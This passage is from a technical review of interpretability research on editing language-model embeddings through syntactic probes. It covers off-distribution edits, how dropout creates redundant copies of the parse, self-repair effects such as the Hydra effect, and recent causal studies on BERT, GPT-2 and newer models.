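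They also measured it in Llama language models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, and copying a learned set of directions from one input to another. Their measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly how far the edited vectors would have to move, on average, to become a natural set. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two natural sets. They did not test gradient edits through a probe, but nothing built into those edits keeps the vectors in the natural range either.

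Leaving that range is harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part of the vector. It can be harmful if the edit activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs, or causes a dormant change, which alters the output only in contexts the experimenter didn't try. Both are possible with long dropout edits, and either could explain the weaker results at the highest dropout rates.

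As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty while learning which directions to edit. For each edited vector v, they average natural vectors that already have the values the edit is supposed to produce. Calling this average c, the penalty is

½‖v − c‖² − ½ cos(v, c)

The penalty is smallest when v and c coincide. On an artificial task, training with this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. At least 99.7 percent of edits produced the right output with either kind of training. The directions learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but cannot rule them out.

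Gradient edits could use the same penalty, which keeps an edited vector close to real examples of what the edit should produce. The penalty that Laguna and colleagues used in image classifiers instead keeps the vector close to its starting point.

Those examples are hard to find for parses. BERT computes only one embedding for "with" in a given ambiguous sentence, so there is no natural embedding for the other parse. The closest substitute might be the embedding from the same sentence preceded by context that makes clear who has the telescope, but that context could change the embedding in other ways.

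Grant and colleagues suggest a simpler check that needs no retraining, which is to project the edited vector onto the main directions in which its nearest natural vectors vary. If the model's answer still follows the chosen parse after this projection, a hidden pathway is a less likely explanation.

### Controls for a dropout edit

Besides the comparison of edits toward two parses, three controls would help to show whether the model uses the parse or the edit changes its output through a side effect. The first is to compare edits of the same length from dropout and standard probes, so that a longer edit cannot explain a larger effect.

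The second control is to move the embedding the same distance in random directions. This is easy to run but a weak test. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given direction, so a random edit moves the embedding only about 4 percent as far along a direction that matters to the model as an edit aimed along that direction. Random edits can show that the model is not fragile in general, but they cannot rule out that the probe-based edit worked by changing a property correlated with the probed one.

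Editing an unrelated property is a harder test. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", the experimenter could use a dropout probe to change the tense of "saw" with an edit of the same length, which should not change the answer to "Who had the telescope?" Likewise, changing the parse should not change the answer to "Who saw the boy?" Unintended changes like these are a practical concern because the control continuations in the GPT-2 study did not behave as expected.

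If a property does correlate with the parse, such as whether the subject is plural, a second edit can test whether that property explains the dropout probe's larger effect. After the dropout edit, the experimenter would restore the subject's original number while keeping the new parse, and use separate validation probes to check both. If the Mask model still preferred the verb that fits the new parse, number could not be the explanation. If the preference disappeared, the larger effect would have come from number.

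## Whether the finding carries over to newer models

Dropout probes have changed the output of two language models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Research on syntax in transformers relies heavily on models from that period. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 30 percent of the results concern BERT itself, and 58 percent concern BERT or one of its variants.

BERT and GPT-2 were also themselves trained with dropout, at a rate of 0.1, as Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Many later models were not, and Meta reports no dropout for its 2023 LLaMA model. If training with dropout made BERT store the parse redundantly, a standard probe might be good enough for newer models trained without it.

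### Training dropout as a source of copies

Dropout encourages a network to store information more than once. At a rate of 0.1, each number that a layer adds to an embedding is missing in a tenth of the training steps, so later layers that depend on a single number lose its information one time in ten. If two numbers carry the same information and the later layers can use either, they lose it only one time in a hundred.

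The same pressure acts on the later layers, which do better if they draw on both copies. So dropout during training should create copies, but it should also make the model less likely to use only one of them. An edit to a single copy would then rarely fail completely.

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) tested the first part of this argument on very small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some networks learned to copy the first of two binary inputs. Others learned to report whether the two inputs differed, which requires both. The researchers trained the networks with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, then split the information that pairs of neurons carry about the next layer into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. This method measures redundancy more directly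 than the overlap that Tucker and colleagues calculated for BERT.

More dropout led to more redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. The networks could also use the extra copies. When Proca and colleagues permanently switched off neurons after training, starting with the least synergistic, networks trained with more dropout kept working for longer. Those that copied an input kept doing so until more than half of their neurons were off. Networks that compared the inputs still failed quickly if the most synergistic neurons were switched off first, because the information needed for the comparison existed only in combinations of neurons.

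The researchers varied the dropout rate and kept the tasks the same, so the results are good evidence that dropout can cause redundancy, but weaker evidence about BERT. A layer of ten neurons has plenty of room for several copies of one binary digit, while everything BERT represents about a word has to fit into 768 numbers, so extra copies are more likely to crowd out other information.

### Editing models pretrained without dropout

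Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT-base and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) on 10 billion tokens of web text, with and without dropout. The models without dropout were better at predicting text. The Pythia models without dropout also scored higher on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. BERT without dropout was better at answering questions and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Developers who train on each text only once therefore have little reason to return to dropout.

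They also tested whether dropout makes a model harder to edit, but only in BERT, and with facts instead of parses. They shuffled the objects of factual statements, trained an edit to make BERT give the new object, and tested it on phrasings that the training had left out. They used two methods:

- MEND trains a small network to convert the gradient from fine-tuning into a change to the model's weights.
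- ReFT leaves the weights alone and learns a change to the embeddings of the first and last tokens at four layers.

MEND succeeded significantly more often in the model without dropout, but the difference was tiny, since all the success rates in Liu and colleagues' plot lie between about 99.2 and 99.7 percent. ReFT succeeded 92 to 94 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store "multiple independent copies" of a fact and that an edit has to change all of them, but they did not look for the copies.

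These results provide little evidence about edits made through a probe. MEND and ReFT are trained using the model's output, so they can find whichever copy the model uses, whereas a probe is trained without that output and can end up reading a copy the model doesn't use. ReFT's equal success is therefore compatible with a large difference in redundancy, and MEND's gap of less than half a percentage point is only weak evidence of one.

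A direct test would take fairly little work, because Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models. Researchers could run the Coordination sentences for masked words through two BERT models, one pretrained with dropout and one without, and edit each model using standard and dropout probes. If training dropout is the main source of redundancy, dropout probes should help less in the model pretrained without it. Masked words suit this test better than questions, because Liu and colleagues used dropout when fine-tuning both models for question answering.

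### Compensation without dropout

Networks trained without dropout can also withstand damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without any dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In each run, they replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt. Many of the replaced outputs came from attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

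In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer than it had in the intact model. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

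Earlier researchers had found similar backup behavior in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout caused it. McGrath and colleagues show that compensation can arise without dropout, and they write that this disproves the earlier explanation. But dropout might still make compensation stronger. Testing that would require comparing the same model trained with and without dropout.

The Hydra effect differs from the redundancy that dropout probes are meant to address. In the two-copy example, one embedding already holds both copies at the time of the edit, and the edit misses one of them. In the Hydra effect, a later layer compensates for what was removed, perhaps with information from the embeddings of other tokens. An edit guided by a probe at the earlier layer cannot change something the model has not yet computed, whatever the probe's dropout rate.

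Some of the compensation may come from a routine rescaling step rather than a backup. Before the output, the model divides the final embedding by a number proportional to its length. Removing the contribution of an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, usually shortens the embedding, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while several models processed ordinary text, and they estimate that perhaps 30 percent of the apparent repair comes from this rescaling.

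Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation that does without a backup. They studied models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as the models judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed this signal gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral one (λ = 0) to the value it has for the opposite kind of statement (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later unit r contributed to the correct verdict. The contributions fell close to a straight line:

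E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The units with negative slopes oppose the signal in the intact model, and this opposition stops when the signal disappears. A backup that switches on only after damage would instead give a flat line followed by a rise.

For example, suppose a signal adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and a counterweight always subtracts half of whatever the signal adds, leaving a net contribution of 1.5. Removing the signal then lowers the logit by 1.5 instead of 3, which looks like repair even though the network has no second copy of the signal. Reversing the signal lowers the logit by 3 instead of 6. A counterweight could therefore halve the effect of an edit to the parse, even if the edit changed every copy.

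Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere in these models. Nobody has yet looked for counterweights in syntax processing.

### Parse probes and grammar scores in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues examined the parse itself in newer models, although without editing anything. Their 32 models range from 14 million to 8 billion parameters, and 21 of them read from left to right, including several versions of Llama. For each model they trained three kinds of parse probe on the Penn Treebank. One was the structural probe, and one was a version of it that may only rotate and stretch the embeddings. The third predicts which word each word depends on. They took the layer where a probe did best on the treebank and applied the probe to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair. They then fitted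 a line across the models:

grammar accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (share of links the probe recovers)

The structural probe gave these results:

| BLiMP tests | β₁ | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves", not "herself") | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Filler-gap dependencies (such as the link between "what" and "buy" in "What did she buy?") | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |

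A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the links scores about 1.3 points higher on grammar. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the differences between models that the line explains, and it can fall below zero when the line explains almost nothing. The other two probes did no better on the full set, with p-values of 0.157 and 0.998.

With only 32 models, this is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. The figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the overall slope. The result for anaphor agreement is statistically significant, but Agarwal and colleagues advise caution. They also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, regardless of context. Its accuracy significantly predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms, which have no obvious connection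 to similarity in meaning.

They also compared probe and model sentence by sentence on four of the hardest BLiMP test suites. For each sentence, they checked whether the probe's tree contained the critical link, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. On three of the four suites, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60 percent of sentences.

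Whether agreement of about 50 percent is low depends on how often the probe and the model are each right. If the probe finds the link in 80 percent of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 50 percent, they would agree half the time even if their errors were unrelated. If both were right 90 percent of the time, unrelated errors would produce 82 percent agreement. The models did poorly on these suites, so agreement of about 50 percent is roughly what we would expect if their errors and the probe's were unrelated.

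Redundancy could contribute to this gap if the copies of the parse differ in quality. Suppose the probe uses the copy that works best on newspaper text, while the model uses a noisier one to find a verb's subject. In some sentences the probe would then recover the right link while the model gave the wrong verb a higher probability. Across models, the probe's score and the grammar score would depend on the quality of different copies. Identical copies would be right or wrong together, so they could not have this effect.

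Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation, since they made no interventions and did not measure redundancy. A model might also choose the grammatical sentence from familiar word sequences, without using a parse. Researchers could investigate by training separate probes on different parts of the embedding. If one of them matched the model's successes and failures much better than a probe trained on the whole embedding, the model would probably be using a copy of the parse that the usual probe neglects.

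### Causal tests from 2024 to 2026

Three more recent studies did intervene, all in models that read from left to right. Hanna and Mueller edited features in Pythia-70m. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026) edited GPT-OSS-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Timkey and Linzen (*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, 2026) edited the smallest version of GPT-2.

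| Study | What they edited | Effect | Control for redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Mueller | Features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses | The model's preferred reading reversed | None |
| McCoy and colleagues | A word or its position, in every affected token and layer | The intended output in 90.3% of cases, averaged over 31 kinds of edit | Partial: a comparison with edits to a single token |
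| Timkey and Linzen | Four attention heads that link verbs to their subjects | Preference for the true subject fell from 0.94 to 0.72 | None |

Hanna and Mueller's positive result doesn't depend on a control for redundancy, because the edit evidently affected something the model uses. But the features they selected capture only part of the mechanism. By themselves, these features reproduced 20 percent of the model's preference on one kind of ambiguity and 348 percent on the other. In the second case, the omitted features probably favored the opposite reading.

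They also found that features for both readings of an ambiguous sentence were active at the same time. This makes the parse harder to edit, for a reason separate from redundancy. An edit may have to weaken the old reading as well as strengthen the new one, and a probe that outputs a single distance for each pair of words cannot show whether the edit has done both.

McCoy and colleagues treated each embedding as a sum of terms, each representing the current word or an earlier one combined with its position in the sentence's structure. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for "polite" as a description of the object and added the term for "polite" as a description of the subject. If the edit worked, GPT-OSS would put the sentence into the present tense as "The polite economists stop the tourists". Such edits worked 98.0 percent of the time for adjectives,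 95.8 percent for relative clauses and 89.2 percent for prepositional phrases. In a separate experiment, edits based on sentence structure succeeded far more often than edits based only on word order.

These terms should be less likely to miss copies of the syntactic information, because they were fitted to reproduce the model's actual embeddings, whereas a probe only has to predict the parse. Ignoring a copy would have left part of each embedding unexplained. In the stick example, an edit based on a fit to the embeddings would change both numbers.

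They also tested how far structural information spreads across tokens. Editing only the changed word's embeddings worked almost as well as editing every affected token when they replaced one word with another, but it failed much more often when they changed a word's position. The 2022 edits to the QA model, which left the question's embeddings unchanged, may have had the same problem. The comparison doesn't show that the tokens hold copies of the same information, because each might hold a different part of the structure and the model might need all of them.

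This method takes much more computation than a probe. The analysis of GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 GPU hours, compared with about 40 for the 1,200 probes in the 2022 QA experiments. The researchers also had to list the possible positions in advance for sentences they generated from a small grammar. Dropout probes learn from ordinary parsed text, so they remain attractive when no such list exists.

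Timkey and Linzen's result is the closest to the failed edit of 2021. In fragments such as "The woman by the window is", they forced the four heads to attend only to "window" when the model processed the verb. They then compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. A score of 1 means that the model predicts the next word as if "woman" were the only noun, and 0 means that it predicts as if "window" were. The score after the edit was 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

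The effect was also hard to distinguish from that of redirecting four randomly chosen heads. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.3 percent of the simulations when measured by the pairs of continuations, above the 5 percent limit Timkey and Linzen had set. The figure was 3.5 percent when measured by the model's predictions for all possible next words.

Timkey and Linzen suggest redundancy as one explanation, since the model may represent the subject elsewhere. Another is that the four heads mattered earlier in training and are now a leftover. Redirecting larger groups of heads could help decide between the two. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and the four in the study are all in the first seven of its 12 layers, so many later heads could still draw on the true subject. If the model switched to the window only when both the four heads and a second group were redirected, redundancy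 would be the better explanation. If redirecting the four heads made no difference even when the second group was redirected too, they would more likely be a leftover.
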